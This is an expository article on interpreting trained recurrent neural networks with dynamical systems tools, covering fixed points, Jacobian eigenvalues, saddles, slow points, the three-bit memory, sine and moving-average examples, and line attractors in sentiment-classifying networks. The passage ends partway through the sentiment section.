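# Interpreting trained neural networks through their fixed points, stability and basins of attraction

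## Fixed points, stability and basins of attraction in a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the examples and the training procedure, but they don't choose the individual weights or write down how the trained network turns an input into an output. Interpretability research tries to work that out. One branch uses dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of quantities that change over time under a fixed rule. This theory suits networks that carry a list of numbers, called the state, from one step to the next. Analysts look for resting points, which are states that stay the same from one step to the next. They then check whether nearby states move toward or away from each resting point, and work out which starting states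 lead to which resting points.

Reading a network's weights directly seldom explains how it works. A fully connected recurrent network of 100 units has 10,000 recurrent weights, and how much each one matters depends on how active its units are. The activity of a single unit is also hard to interpret, because networks do not usually keep one concept in one neuron (*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, 2026). The same is true of brains. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which task variables could still be decoded from the population's activity when the analysis excluded individually selective neurons. Networks trained on the same task can also differ widely in their weights while sharing the same layout of fixed points, as Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) report in *The Forward-Backward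 Disconnect*, a survey of neural architectures.

### From weights to a vector field

Al Mubasher and Awad separate static networks, which map an input to an output and keep nothing for the next input, from dynamical ones, whose internal state evolves and shapes later outputs. Write x for the state. With n units, x is a point in an n-dimensional space. If time runs continuously, the network defines

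dx/dt = F(x),

and if it runs in steps,

x(t+1) = F(x(t)).

F(x) is the velocity of the state in continuous time, but in discrete time it is the next state, and the movement is F(x) − x. The velocity or movement at each point of the space can be drawn as an arrow, and together the arrows make up a vector field. Running the network means following the arrows. A fixed point is a state x* where the arrow has zero length, so F(x*) = 0 in continuous time and F(x*) = x* in discrete time.

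The weights determine every arrow in the velocity field, but an analyst can study the field without tracing what each weight contributes. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026) call this dynamical interpretability in *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODEs for classification purposes*. This approach requires the state to stay in one space and follow one rule throughout. An ordinary feedforward network may pass its data through layers of different widths, each with its own weights, in which case no single velocity field describes it.

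Most recurrent networks also receive an input at each step, which affects their next state. Analysts therefore hold the input constant, often at zero, and search for the network's fixed points under that input. The fixed points may shift when the input changes, and at certain input values some may appear, vanish or change stability, which is called a bifurcation.

### A worked example: dx/dt = x − x³

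A single unit is enough to show all the main ideas. *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions* (Dabholkar and Barak, 2025) starts with the equation dx/dt = x − x³. The right-hand side factors into x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is zero at the three fixed points, −1, 0 and 1.

Away from the fixed points at −1, 0 and 1, the sign of x − x³ gives the direction of motion. It is positive below −1, so the state rises toward −1, and negative between −1 and 0, so the state falls toward −1. It is positive between 0 and 1, so the state rises toward 1, and negative above 1, so the state falls toward 1. The state therefore converges to −1 from any start below 0 and to 1 from any start above 0.

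The slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², also determines whether a fixed point is stable, so there is no need to examine the whole line. A small displacement u from a fixed point obeys du/dt ≈ λu, where λ is the slope at that point, so u changes by a factor of e^(λt) over a time t.

| Fixed point | Slope | Small displacements | Starting states that end there |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | shrink | all x below 0 |
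| 0 | 1 | grow | only x = 0 itself |
| 1 | −2 | shrink | all x above 0 |

The points −1 and 1 are attractors, and the last column lists their basins of attraction. The point 0 is unstable, so no real system would stay at it for long, since the slightest noise would push it away. The point still matters because it is the separatrix, the boundary between the two basins.

This equation has an exact solution, x(t) = x₀e^t / √(1 − x₀² + x₀²e^(2t)) for a start at x₀. A state that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.5 after about 1.75 units of time, while one that starts at 0.01 needs about 4.06. Each tenfold reduction in the starting distance from the separatrix at x = 0 adds roughly 2.3 units, so a slow decision is a sign that the state started near the separatrix.

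A computer runs the equation in steps of length h, using the update x + h(x − x³), which has the same fixed points, −1, 0 and 1. A fixed point of the update is stable when the slope there has absolute value below 1. The slope is 1 − 2h at −1 and 1, and 1 + h at 0. With h = 0.1 the slopes are 0.8 and 1.1, so −1 and 1 are still stable and 0 is still unstable. With h above 1, −1 and 1 also repel, so the stability of a network defined by a differential equation can depend on the step size used to run it.

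The same layout occurs in biology. Izhikevich's textbook chapter *One-Dimensional Systems* analyzes a model with parameters from a neuron in a rat's visual cortex. The model has a resting voltage near −53 millivolts, an excited one near +30, and an unstable one near −40 between them. If a push from rest leaves the voltage below −40, it returns to rest, but a push past −40 makes it rise to the excited state, so the unstable point is the neuron's threshold.

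### Many dimensions: modes, saddles and separatrices

With n units, the single slope becomes an n-by-n table of slopes, the Jacobian J. The entry in row i and column j is ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, the effect of a small change in unit j on the motion of unit i. In continuous time, a small displacement u from a fixed point obeys du/dt ≈ Ju, so each unit's displacement can affect every other's.

An eigenvector of J is a direction v for which Jv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. A displacement along v stays along v and grows or shrinks by a factor of e^(λt), as in the one-dimensional case. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together are called a mode. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, in which case the state spirals. The real part sets the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part sets the speed of rotation. In discrete time, each step multiplies the displacement by λ, so it shrinks if |λ| < 1 and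 grows if |λ| > 1. With λ = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the displacement remains after ten steps, while with λ = 0.99, 37% remains after a hundred. A recurrent network can therefore hold information over time in modes with eigenvalues near one. A line attractor is the limiting case, with no decay along the line.

In Pacifico and colleagues' network, the velocity at state x is −x + A₁f(A₂x + b₂) + b₁, where A₁ and A₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constants, and f is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit. The Jacobian is −I + A₁DA₂, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of f at each hidden unit. The term −x lowers every eigenvalue by one, so a fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of A₁DA₂ have real part below one. Because D changes with the state, the same weights can produce an attractor at one state and a repelling point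 at another, which is much of the reason the weights alone are so uninformative.

A fixed point is stable when all its eigenvalues have negative real part, and it is a saddle when some have negative real part and others positive. Adding a second coordinate with dy/dt = −y to the one-dimensional example gives stable points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), each with eigenvalues −2 and −1. The origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so it is a saddle that repels along the horizontal direction and attracts along the vertical one. States on the vertical line x = 0 converge to the saddle, and all others converge to the stable point on their side, so this line is the separatrix between the two basins. If the second coordinate instead follows dy/dt = y − y³, there are nine fixed points: four stable points, four saddles, and the origin, which repels in every direction.

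In a network with 64 units, a saddle with a single repelling direction lies on a 63-dimensional separatrix. The separatrix is generally curved, and the saddle's eigenvectors determine only its orientation at the saddle. Dabholkar and Barak stress that fixed points alone do not describe how the basins are arranged.

A continuous system on a line can have only stable points as attractors. In the plane it can also have stable cycles, and in three or more dimensions it can be chaotic, with nearby states separating exponentially fast. Two stable points on a line must have an unstable one between them, but in higher dimensions the boundary between their basins may contain an unstable cycle and no fixed point.

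### What linearisation licenses

The eigenvalues describe a linear system, which the Hartman–Grobman theorem relates to the nonlinear network. The theorem applies to hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero (in discrete time, a magnitude of exactly one). Near such a point, a continuous and reversible change of coordinates turns the trajectories of the nonlinear system into those of its linearisation. A point that is stable in the linearisation is therefore stable in the network, and a saddle remains a saddle with the same number of attracting and repelling directions.

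The change of coordinates may bend and stretch space, so the theorem gives the kind of motion but does not guarantee exact distances. This is rather coarse for saddles, so the lecture notes *Applied Dynamical Systems* (2018) add the stable manifold, which is the set of all states that flow into the saddle.

The theorem also does not specify the size of the neighbourhood. In the example, the linear system at 0 predicts that a state starting at 0.01 grows as 0.01e^t. After 4.06 units of time, the prediction is 0.58 and the true value is 0.5, a tolerable error. After 10 units, the prediction is 220 and the true value is almost exactly 1. The attractors at −1 and 1 cannot be inferred from the eigenvalue at 0. A guarantee over a whole region requires another tool, such as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every trajectory toward the fixed point.

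The theorem also does not cover fixed points with marginal eigenvalues. The equations dx/dt = x³, dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = x² all have slope zero at 0, so they share the linearisation dx/dt = 0, in which nothing moves. Yet the origin repels nearby states in x³ and attracts them in −x³, while in x² it attracts states on the left and repels those on the right. This is a problem for studying trained networks, because a network that stores a graded quantity along a line attractor relies on a marginal direction. The theorem does not cover slow points either, because the state still drifts there. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledge the theoretical problem with non-hyperbolic points but add that it has not seemed to cause major trouble in practice. Since this is an observation from experience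 and not a proof, each new network still has to be checked against its own simulated behaviour.

### Explaining one output and describing a mechanism

A more familiar kind of explanation starts from a single output. A saliency map for an image classifier takes the gradient of the output score with respect to each pixel and shades the pixel accordingly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that such methods indicate which inputs matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model processes them. They add that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the model's own parameters. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of just-so stories, which happen to fit a network's behaviour on some range of inputs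 but have nothing to do with how it works.

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ illustrates the difference when the starting state is treated as the input and the state after 5 units of time as the output. The sign of the input determines whether the output is near 1, as with a start of 0.3, or near −1, as with a start of −0.3. Yet at 0.3 the gradient of the output with respect to the input is only about 0.0017, because that start lies well inside a basin where all trajectories converge to 1. One needs to know the basins to see why the gradient is so small.

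This section uses *mechanism* in the fairly demanding sense of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. Hu and colleagues allow that the mechanism of a recurrent computation may consist of trajectories through a state space. Fixed-point analysis, like a saliency map, is done after training, but unlike a saliency map it describes the rule that produces all the outputs.

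Knowing the rule that governs a system does not always make its outputs easy to predict. The Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, has only three equations. Pacifico and colleagues say that being able to draw a nonlinear system's vector field does not make the system transparent. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026), a study of trained networks of oscillators, finds chaotic motion over much of the range of damping it examines. The state of these networks has a physical meaning and its motion can be plotted, but when the motion is chaotic, why a given input yields a given output is as hard to explain as in any other chaotic system.

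### Four tests

A map of fixed points and basins is a hypothesis about a network, and it can be wrong or fail to explain what the network does. Barez and colleagues propose a broad scheme for evaluating claims about mechanisms, whose measures include completeness, causal validity and usefulness to people. Four tests matter most for a dynamical description.

A description of a network's fixed points, their stability and their basins of attraction should predict the network's output for starting states or inputs that were not used in the analysis. Barez and colleagues propose having people forecast a model's behaviour on held-out inputs both with and without the explanation. The comparison is needed because many behaviours are easy to guess without any theory.

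One test of a fixed-point account is whether it predicts the effects of interventions. In the example, a state at 0.3 that receives a push of −0.2 should still end at 1, and a push of −0.4 should send it to −1. Dabholkar and Barak use their estimated separatrices to design the smallest push that changes a trained network's final state. Finding that an intervention has some effect is only weak evidence, because, as Hu and colleagues point out, a change in behaviour after disturbing a component shows that the component matters but not what it does. A good prediction also specifies where and when the effect should appear, and which quantities should not change.

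Smith and colleagues measure the error of the linearised network as the distance between the state it predicts and the network's true state, divided by the length of the true state. This error means little without the time span of the prediction, because a prediction can be accurate one step ahead and very poor a hundred steps ahead. With the standard method, errors built up over many steps until the predicted trajectory diverged, so they had to restart the linear prediction from the true state at every step. Barez and colleagues' measure of unexplained variance is a useful addition. It divides the mean squared reconstruction error by the variance of the true activity, so a value of one is no better than guessing the average.

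The two basins of attraction of dx/dt = x − x³ cover every starting state except 0. Nobody can check a 100-dimensional state space that thoroughly, so a claim about how much of it the basins cover needs a stated range, such as the states the network visits on its test inputs or a region for which someone has a proof. Numerical searches for fixed points usually start from visited states, so they can miss an attractor elsewhere, and an unusual input or a deliberate push may take the network there.

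## Small recurrent networks: a three-bit memory, a sine generator and a moving average

The fixed-point method for trained recurrent networks began with three small examples in *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013). They trained one network to remember three bits, another to produce sine waves and a third to average pairs of numbers, then used fixed points to work out how each network did its task. Al Mubasher and Awad trace this line of research to that article. Earlier researchers had studied networks with known attractors, usually built in by hand, whereas Sussillo and Barak had to find attractors that training had produced.

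### Finding fixed points by minimising speed

For a network of 1,000 units, F(x) = 0 is a system of 1,000 nonlinear equations in 1,000 unknowns. Simulation can find some of the solutions. Running the network forward until its state stops changing leads to a stable fixed point, and running it backward in time leads to a point that repels in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because a saddle repels in some directions whichever way time runs.

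Sussillo and Barak replaced the equations with a minimisation. They defined

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²,

where |F(x)| is the speed of the state at x, so q is the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass moving at that speed. It is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. An optimiser that moves x downhill on q doesn't follow the network's own arrows, so it doesn't matter whether the arrows near a fixed point lead in or out. At a small displacement u from a fixed point, F is approximately Ju, where J is the Jacobian, and q is approximately ½|Ju|². This rises in every direction unless J has a zero eigenvalue. Saddles therefore sit at the bottom of a bowl in q, just as attractors do.

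q usually has many local minima, and each run of the optimiser ends in only one. Sussillo and Barak therefore ran each trained network on its task, recorded the states it passed through, and started the optimiser from a random subset of them. Starting from these states focuses the search on the region the network uses. They then computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point they found.

### A two-dimensional example

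Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two equations:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The second right-hand side is zero when x₂ = x₁/2. The first is then zero when x₁ is 0, 1 or −1, so there are three fixed points. The Jacobian at (x₁, x₂) has the rows (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and (½, −1).

| Fixed point | Rows of the Jacobian | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) and (½, −1) | 0.37 and −1.37 | saddle |
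| (1, ½) | (−1, 0) and (½, −1) | −1 and −1 | attractor |
| (−1, −½) | (−1, 0) and (½, −1) | −1 and −1 | attractor |

Running the equations from (0.1, 0) takes the state away from the saddle at (0, 0) and on to the attractor at (1, ½), whereas minimising q takes it to the saddle. Near the saddle, the curvature of q is given by the matrix JᵀJ, whose eigenvalues are about 2.13 and 0.12. Both are positive, so the saddle is a minimum of q, even though J has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Because q curves much less in one direction than in the other, simple gradient descent is slow. Sussillo and Barak's optimiser avoids much of this problem by using JᵀJ as an estimate of the curvature.

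### The three-bit memory

The first trained network had 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input was zero most of the time and occasionally carried a short pulse of +1 or −1. Each output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input, whatever happened on the other two. Engineers call a circuit that stores one bit this way a flip-flop. Three bits have eight possible combinations, so the network needed eight distinct memories. The training method, FORCE, changed only the output weights, but because the outputs fed back into the network, this also changed its internal dynamics.

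Sussillo and Barak drove the network through all the transitions between memories, picked 600 of the states it visited, and minimised q starting from each with the inputs switched off. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. The last two had four unstable directions each.

A saddle with one unstable direction gathers states from a large region and sends them one of two ways. When Sussillo and Barak started the network just to either side of one, it ended at two different memories. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) describe the typical layout for this task as a cube, with the stable points at the corners and the unstable ones along the edges. A cube has only 12 edges, one for each pair of adjacent corners, but in the 2013 network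 some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Sussillo and Barak contrast this with networks designed to store eight patterns, which have no such redundant saddles. The two points with four unstable directions also had no obvious use. Trajectories that started beside them led to three of the memories.

To test whether the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak took the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and raised the input pulse from 0 to its normal size of 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer and closer to the saddle, and then it switched to the new memory. This is expected if the saddle lies on the separatrix between the two memories, because a weak pulse would leave the state on the old side, where it returns to the old memory.

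This is decent evidence, but it covers only one of the 24 single-bit transitions, and Sussillo and Barak did not predict the critical pulse size in advance. They could not have predicted it from the saddle alone, because a pulse may carry the state across the separatrix at some distance from the saddle.

### The sine generator

The second network had 200 units and one input, which stayed constant throughout a run. The input's value specified which of 51 sine waves the network should produce, at frequencies between 0.1 and 0.6 radians per second. The slowest wave took about 63 seconds per cycle and the fastest about 10.

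A network that produces a sine wave never comes to rest, so it wasn't clear that fixed points would help explain it. Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of each of the 51 oscillations. For the four slowest, they also found a second one outside the oscillation, which they set aside. Each central point had 198 stable directions and two unstable ones, whose eigenvalues were a complex pair a ± iω. Near such a point, the state spirals outward, turning through ω radians per second. If the linearisation still holds as far out as the oscillation, ω should match the frequency of the sine wave.

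The linear description worked for all 51 frequencies, although Sussillo and Barak show the agreement in a plot and give no figure for the error. They also checked why it worked so far from the fixed point, and found that the linear term in the expansion of F was at least twice as large as the quadratic one along every trajectory.

Since a is positive, the oscillations of the linear system would grow forever, whereas the network's settle at a constant size. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, captured this settling in a 100-unit sine generator by fitting polynomial equations to the motion on a curved two-dimensional surface that passes through the unstable fixed point. The fitted equations have a stable cycle that attracts all other trajectories on the surface. With the input set for 1.9 cycles per second, the equations gave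 a frequency of 1.92, and the full network ran at 1.91. The equations' normalised error in reproducing whole trajectories was much larger, at about 0.5. Small errors in frequency may explain some of this, because the timing difference they cause grows over time.

### Fixed points that depend on the input

The sine generator's fixed points exist only while its input is on, so Sussillo and Barak had to include the right input value in F when they minimised q. They could leave the inputs out for the three-bit memory because the pulses were brief and they were studying what the network did between pulses.

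The same approach works when the input changes in steps. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained a 256-unit network to remember a direction on a circle and report it after a delay. Apart from noise, the input was constant within each period of the task, so they searched for fixed points in each period separately. For the delay period, they found a ring of approximate fixed points, where each position represents a direction. They found another ring for the response period.

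To test whether these were the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues blended the two inputs in steps of 5% and repeated the search at each step. They found a ring at every blend. It turned gradually from a position where it had no effect on the output to one where it produced the response. The network thus seems to use one structure for both jobs, and the change of input moves it into place. If the ring had broken up along the way, the result would have been harder to interpret, because some other route between the two inputs might still have preserved it.

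An input that changes at every step is more difficult, because the fixed point moves before the state can settle. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) studies an extreme case, an image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine, by treating the input at each step as frozen and finding the fixed point for that step. At these points the largest eigenvalue of the update had a median size of 0.15, well below the stability limit of 1. The state followed the moving fixed point almost exactly one step behind.

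So fixed points can describe a network that never reaches them, at least when the attraction is this strong. Most of that attraction doesn't come from training, however, since the median was even lower, at 0.05, in an untrained version of the model. Training may have shaped the path of the fixed point, and an explanation of the classifier's answers would have to be based on that path.

### Slow points and ghosts

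Some networks remember without any fixed point at the remembered state. Sussillo and Barak explain how this can work with another pair of equations:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a)

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

At a fixed point x₂ = x₁, so the first equation becomes (x₁ − ½)² = −a. For negative a there are two fixed points, a saddle and an attractor. They move toward each other as a rises and merge in a bifurcation at a = 0. For positive a there are no fixed points.

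When a is slightly positive, the function q still has a minimum at (½, ½ + a/2). The state moves slowly there, at a speed of a/√2, and nearby trajectories funnel through the region. Sussillo and Barak call such a minimum the ghost of a fixed point. The Jacobian there has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and its eigenvalues are 0, along (1, 1), and −2, along (1, −1). (The article prints the second as −√2, but multiplying the matrix by (1, −1) gives (−2, 2).) The state therefore moves quickly onto the diagonal and then drifts slowly along it.

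For small a, drifting past the ghost takes roughly 2π/√a, which is about 63 units of time for a = 0.01 and 630 for a = 0.0001. If a task requires a memory to last 30 units, a ghost with a small enough a is enough, and nothing in training favours a true fixed point over it. With noise, nobody could distinguish the two by observing the network's behaviour.

Linearising at a slow point needs more care than at a fixed point, because the expansion

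F(x + u) ≈ F(x) + Ju + (terms of order u²)

begins with a constant that isn't zero. The linear term has to outweigh both this constant and the quadratic terms. It outweighs the constant only when u is large enough, and the quadratic terms only when u is small enough. Sussillo and Barak conclude that the linear description holds in a region shaped like a ring around the slow point. The slower the point, the smaller the hole in the middle. In practice they found the constant negligible, but they kept it in their equations.

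### The moving average

The third network made heavy use of slow points. It had 100 units and received pulses with values between −1 and 1, at random intervals of 5 to 30 seconds. After each pulse, it had to output the average of the last two pulses. It therefore had to store two values and, when a new pulse arrived, move the more recent stored value into the place of the older one. The trained network was very accurate, with a mean squared error of around 10⁻⁷.

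An engineer might build such a memory as a plane of stable fixed points, with one direction for each stored number. Training produced something close to this, a two-dimensional surface of slow points. At every slow point, two eigenvalues were approximately zero and activity along the other 98 directions decayed quickly, so a state near the surface falls onto it and then almost stops.

Sussillo and Barak also found two fixed points on the surface, one that attracts along it in both directions and one that attracts in one direction and repels in the other. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds from many of the slow points, the states drifted along the surface, and the two fixed points shaped this drift. A normal trial took only about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter much. The stored numbers are thus only temporarily stable, and a description of where the network ends up after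 unlimited time would not explain how it works.

Sussillo and Barak ran a more demanding test by replacing the network with its linearisations at 2,000 slow points. At each time step, they moved the state according to the linear system at the nearest slow point. They simulated the full network during each one-second pulse, because the pulse pushed the state hard, and then ran the full network and the linear version for 20 seconds. The linear version reproduced the storage of the new value with a mean squared error of 0.0067, and the shift of the previous value into the older place with an error of 0.074.

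The pulses are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their variance is one third. The linear version leaves about 2% of that variance unexplained for the new value. For the older value, it leaves roughly 22% unexplained, if the stored values in the test were spread similarly. The linear pieces account for most of the network's behavior but are much less precise than the network itself. Part of the difficulty may be in the choice of pieces, as Smith and colleagues list the choice of expansion point among the main challenges of this kind of analysis.

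Finally, Sussillo and Barak added random noise to the recurrent weights to see whether the surface depended on fine tuning. With noise of standard deviation 0.006, the output drifted visibly but its mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average. The surface was still in about the same place, though every slow point on it had become faster. They had no explanation for its survival. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) offers an explanation based on a theorem about surfaces that attract nearby states much faster than states move along them. A small change to the weights shifts such a surface by a similarly small distance without destroying it. This guarantee doesn't extend to the individual fixed points of an ideal plane, which would explain why trained networks have surfaces of slow points instead.

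### What the search can get wrong

The optimiser can stop where q is small but not zero, because the gradient of q is JᵀF, which can vanish without F being zero if J is singular. Some of these minima are useful ghosts and others may be of no interest. Distinguishing a ghost from a fixed point also depends on numerical precision. The two fixed points of the moving-average network had q values around 10⁻²¹, and Sussillo and Barak concede that they may have been ghosts, though it would make no practical difference.

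The choice of threshold for slow points matters more. Sussillo and Barak mapped the moving-average surface with points where q was at most 10⁻⁴. At that limit the speed is 0.014 per second, so a state moving at a constant speed could travel about 0.4 in a 30-second trial. For the linear test they used a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, which reduces that distance to 0.0004. They describe this as a compromise, because stricter limits give better linearisations but cover less of the surface. Driscoll and colleagues accepted values from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁵, chosen case by case to bring out the relevant dynamics.

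Marraffa and colleagues criticise such thresholds as subjective and reject linearisation around slow points. They re-examined a ring of slow points in a 256-unit network that performed the same direction-memory task as Driscoll and colleagues' network. According to their fitted equations, the ring contains only two true fixed points, one stable and one unstable, joined by two slow paths. Given unlimited time, nearly every remembered direction would drift to the stable point.

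Over the length of a trial, the two accounts predict much the same thing, and Driscoll and colleagues state that their fixed points include approximate ones. Over longer delays, the account with two fixed points predicts which way each memory will drift, while a ring of equally good resting places predicts no preferred direction. The slow-point description is therefore good enough for explaining correct answers, but the account with two fixed points is better for explaining errors.

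The search may also miss fixed points without any sign of this in its output. One partial remedy is to keep searching until new starting states stop producing new points. *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2022) does this for random networks and estimates the total from the slowing rate of discovery. This estimate can't include points that the starting states never lead to. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, instead follow curves through the state space, aiming to solve the fixed-point equations globally. An exact search is possible for some networks made of linear pieces. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) demonstrates this on a 128-unit network with 17 fixed points, some of which an approximate method missed.

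The tasks were also deliberately simple. Sussillo and Barak knew that the three-bit memory network needed eight memories and the moving-average network needed to store two numbers, so they could recognise eight attractors and a two-dimensional surface as the answers. They left open whether the method would help with harder problems. Versteeg and colleagues now recommend the three-bit memory as an entry-level test for methods that infer dynamics from neural recordings. In the hardest of their three tasks, a network controls a simulated arm with six muscles, and its commands constantly change its own inputs. They report that the computations in this network are not yet well understood.

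### FixedPointFinder and current practice

In 2018 Matthew Golub and David Sussillo published FixedPointFinder, a free toolbox that automates the search for fixed points. It originally worked with networks built in the machine-learning library TensorFlow and now also supports PyTorch. According to the documentation on ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page, the user must supply a differentiable function that turns an input and a state into the next state, a set of starting states, and an input to hold constant during the search, which can differ for each starting state. The toolbox returns the fixed points it finds and the Jacobian at each one. Because it works in discrete time, it minimises the change in state from one step to the next.

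The bundled example repeats the three-bit memory with a 16-unit LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets. This network also has eight stable fixed points with saddles between them, so the layout doesn't depend on having 1,000 units or on the FORCE training method. The toolbox once included automated tests on networks with known fixed points, but these stopped working after software upgrades in 2022 and 2023.

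Recent studies still follow the 2013 method closely. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from 1,000 states sampled during normal behaviour, and accepts a point if its speed is orders of magnitude below the speeds the network normally reaches. This rule is sensible because it ties the threshold to the network's own activity. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses only six starting states for each rhythm (the average state and five slightly disturbed copies of it) and groups the results to remove duplicates. Six starting states this close together can find a fixed point near the average activity but give little information about the rest of the state space.

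Researchers also use the method to compare two networks. *JEDI* (2026) does this to test a model that infers dynamics from recorded activity, checking whether the model's fixed points resemble those of the network that produced the recordings. The speed tolerance was 10⁻¹⁵ for this simulated task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex. Thresholds from different studies are hard to compare. Halving a simulation's time step, for example, halves the movement per step and reduces its square to a quarter, although the underlying differential equation is the same.

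Analysts usually switch off noise before they search for fixed points, assuming that this doesn't move the points. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) shows that this assumption can fail when the noise enters before a unit's nonlinear function. Because the function is curved, random pushes up and down don't cancel, and the average motion differs from the motion without noise. The study therefore searches twice, once without noise and once with a version of q that accounts for it. For a network trained with this kind of noise, the usual noise-free search finds the fixed points of a slightly different system from the one that performed the task.

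## Recurrent networks that judge the sentiment of reviews

Sussillo and Barak's networks received simple artificial signals, and it was clear in advance what each network had to remember. Text is harder because a review may contain hundreds of words, with no indication of which ones matter. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, then used fixed points to work out how the networks did so.

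Transformers have since largely replaced recurrent networks in language work, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the 2019 result among the findings on recurrent networks that set the pattern for later work on transformers.

### A line of slow points

The networks process a review one word at a time and update their state after each word. After the last word, a readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. The sign of the total determines whether the review is classified as positive or negative.

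Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network. The LSTM, the GRU and the update-gate network have gates that control what they keep, while the "vanilla" network has no gates. The training data came from three datasets: 500,000 reviews of businesses from Yelp, 50,000 strongly worded film reviews from IMDB, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their main example is the LSTM trained on Yelp.

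The activity of single units in this LSTM seemed hard to interpret, but two or three directions in the state space accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state across 1,000 test reviews. The state started near the middle of the small region it occupied. Words like "amazing" moved it toward one end and words like "horrible" toward the other, while neutral words hardly moved it.

This looked like a line attractor, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested two of its implications. Without input, the state should quickly settle and then stay put. When they started the network from random states with no input, the state's speed fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The fixed points should also form a line. By minimising q with the input at zero, they found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. These lay along a gentle curve whose main direction matched the readout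 weights, so the state's position on the curve determines the predicted sentiment.

As in the moving-average network, "approximate" means that the state may still drift slowly. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* gives the example of a two-unit network with an exact line of fixed points. Almost any small change to its weights leaves only one stable point, or two stable points with a saddle between them, and the state drifts slowly along what used to be the line.

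### What a word adds and where the network stores it

Let x(t) be the state after word t and w(t) the vector that represents this word. The network computes x(t) = F(x(t−1), w(t)). Near a fixed point x* for zero input, this is approximately

x(t) ≈ F(x*, 0) + J(x(t−1) − x*) + Bw(t).

J is the Jacobian with respect to the state, as before. B is the input Jacobian, which describes how each unit responds to a small change in the input. Since F(x*, 0) ≈ x*, the displacement u(t) = x(t) − x* follows

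u(t) ≈ Ju(t−1) + Bw(t).

A word displaces the state by Bw, and each later step multiplies this displacement by J. If k more words follow, the word contributes JᵏBw to the final state.

Splitting this contribution into modes requires two sets of eigenvectors. A right eigenvector r satisfies Jr = λr, and is the ordinary kind of eigenvector. A left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. If each pair is scaled so that ℓᵀr = 1, then

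JᵏBw = Σ λᵏ r (ℓᵀBw),

where the sum runs over all modes. The term ℓᵀBw is a single number, and it measures how much of the word's push enters the mode. The right eigenvector r is the direction in which the network stores that amount, and λᵏ is the fraction that remains after k more words.

A small example shows why both eigenvectors are needed. Suppose J has the rows (1, 1) and (0, ½), so its eigenvalues are 1 and ½. For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is (1, 0) and the left one is (1, 2). The network stores information along the horizontal axis, the direction of the right eigenvector. A vertical push of (0, 1) is at right angles to this axis, yet it becomes (1, ½), then (1½, ¼), and approaches (2, 0), so it has a permanent effect. A push of (2, −1) points mostly along the axis, but its dot product with the left eigenvector is zero, so it halves at every step and dies away. From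 the right eigenvector alone, an analyst would wrongly expect the network to lose the first push and keep most of the second.

In the LSTM, the product ℓᵀBw for the slowest mode was close to zero for neutral words and large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs. This held at fixed points all along the line. That mode's right eigenvector pointed along the line, as expected if the network adds up evidence along it.

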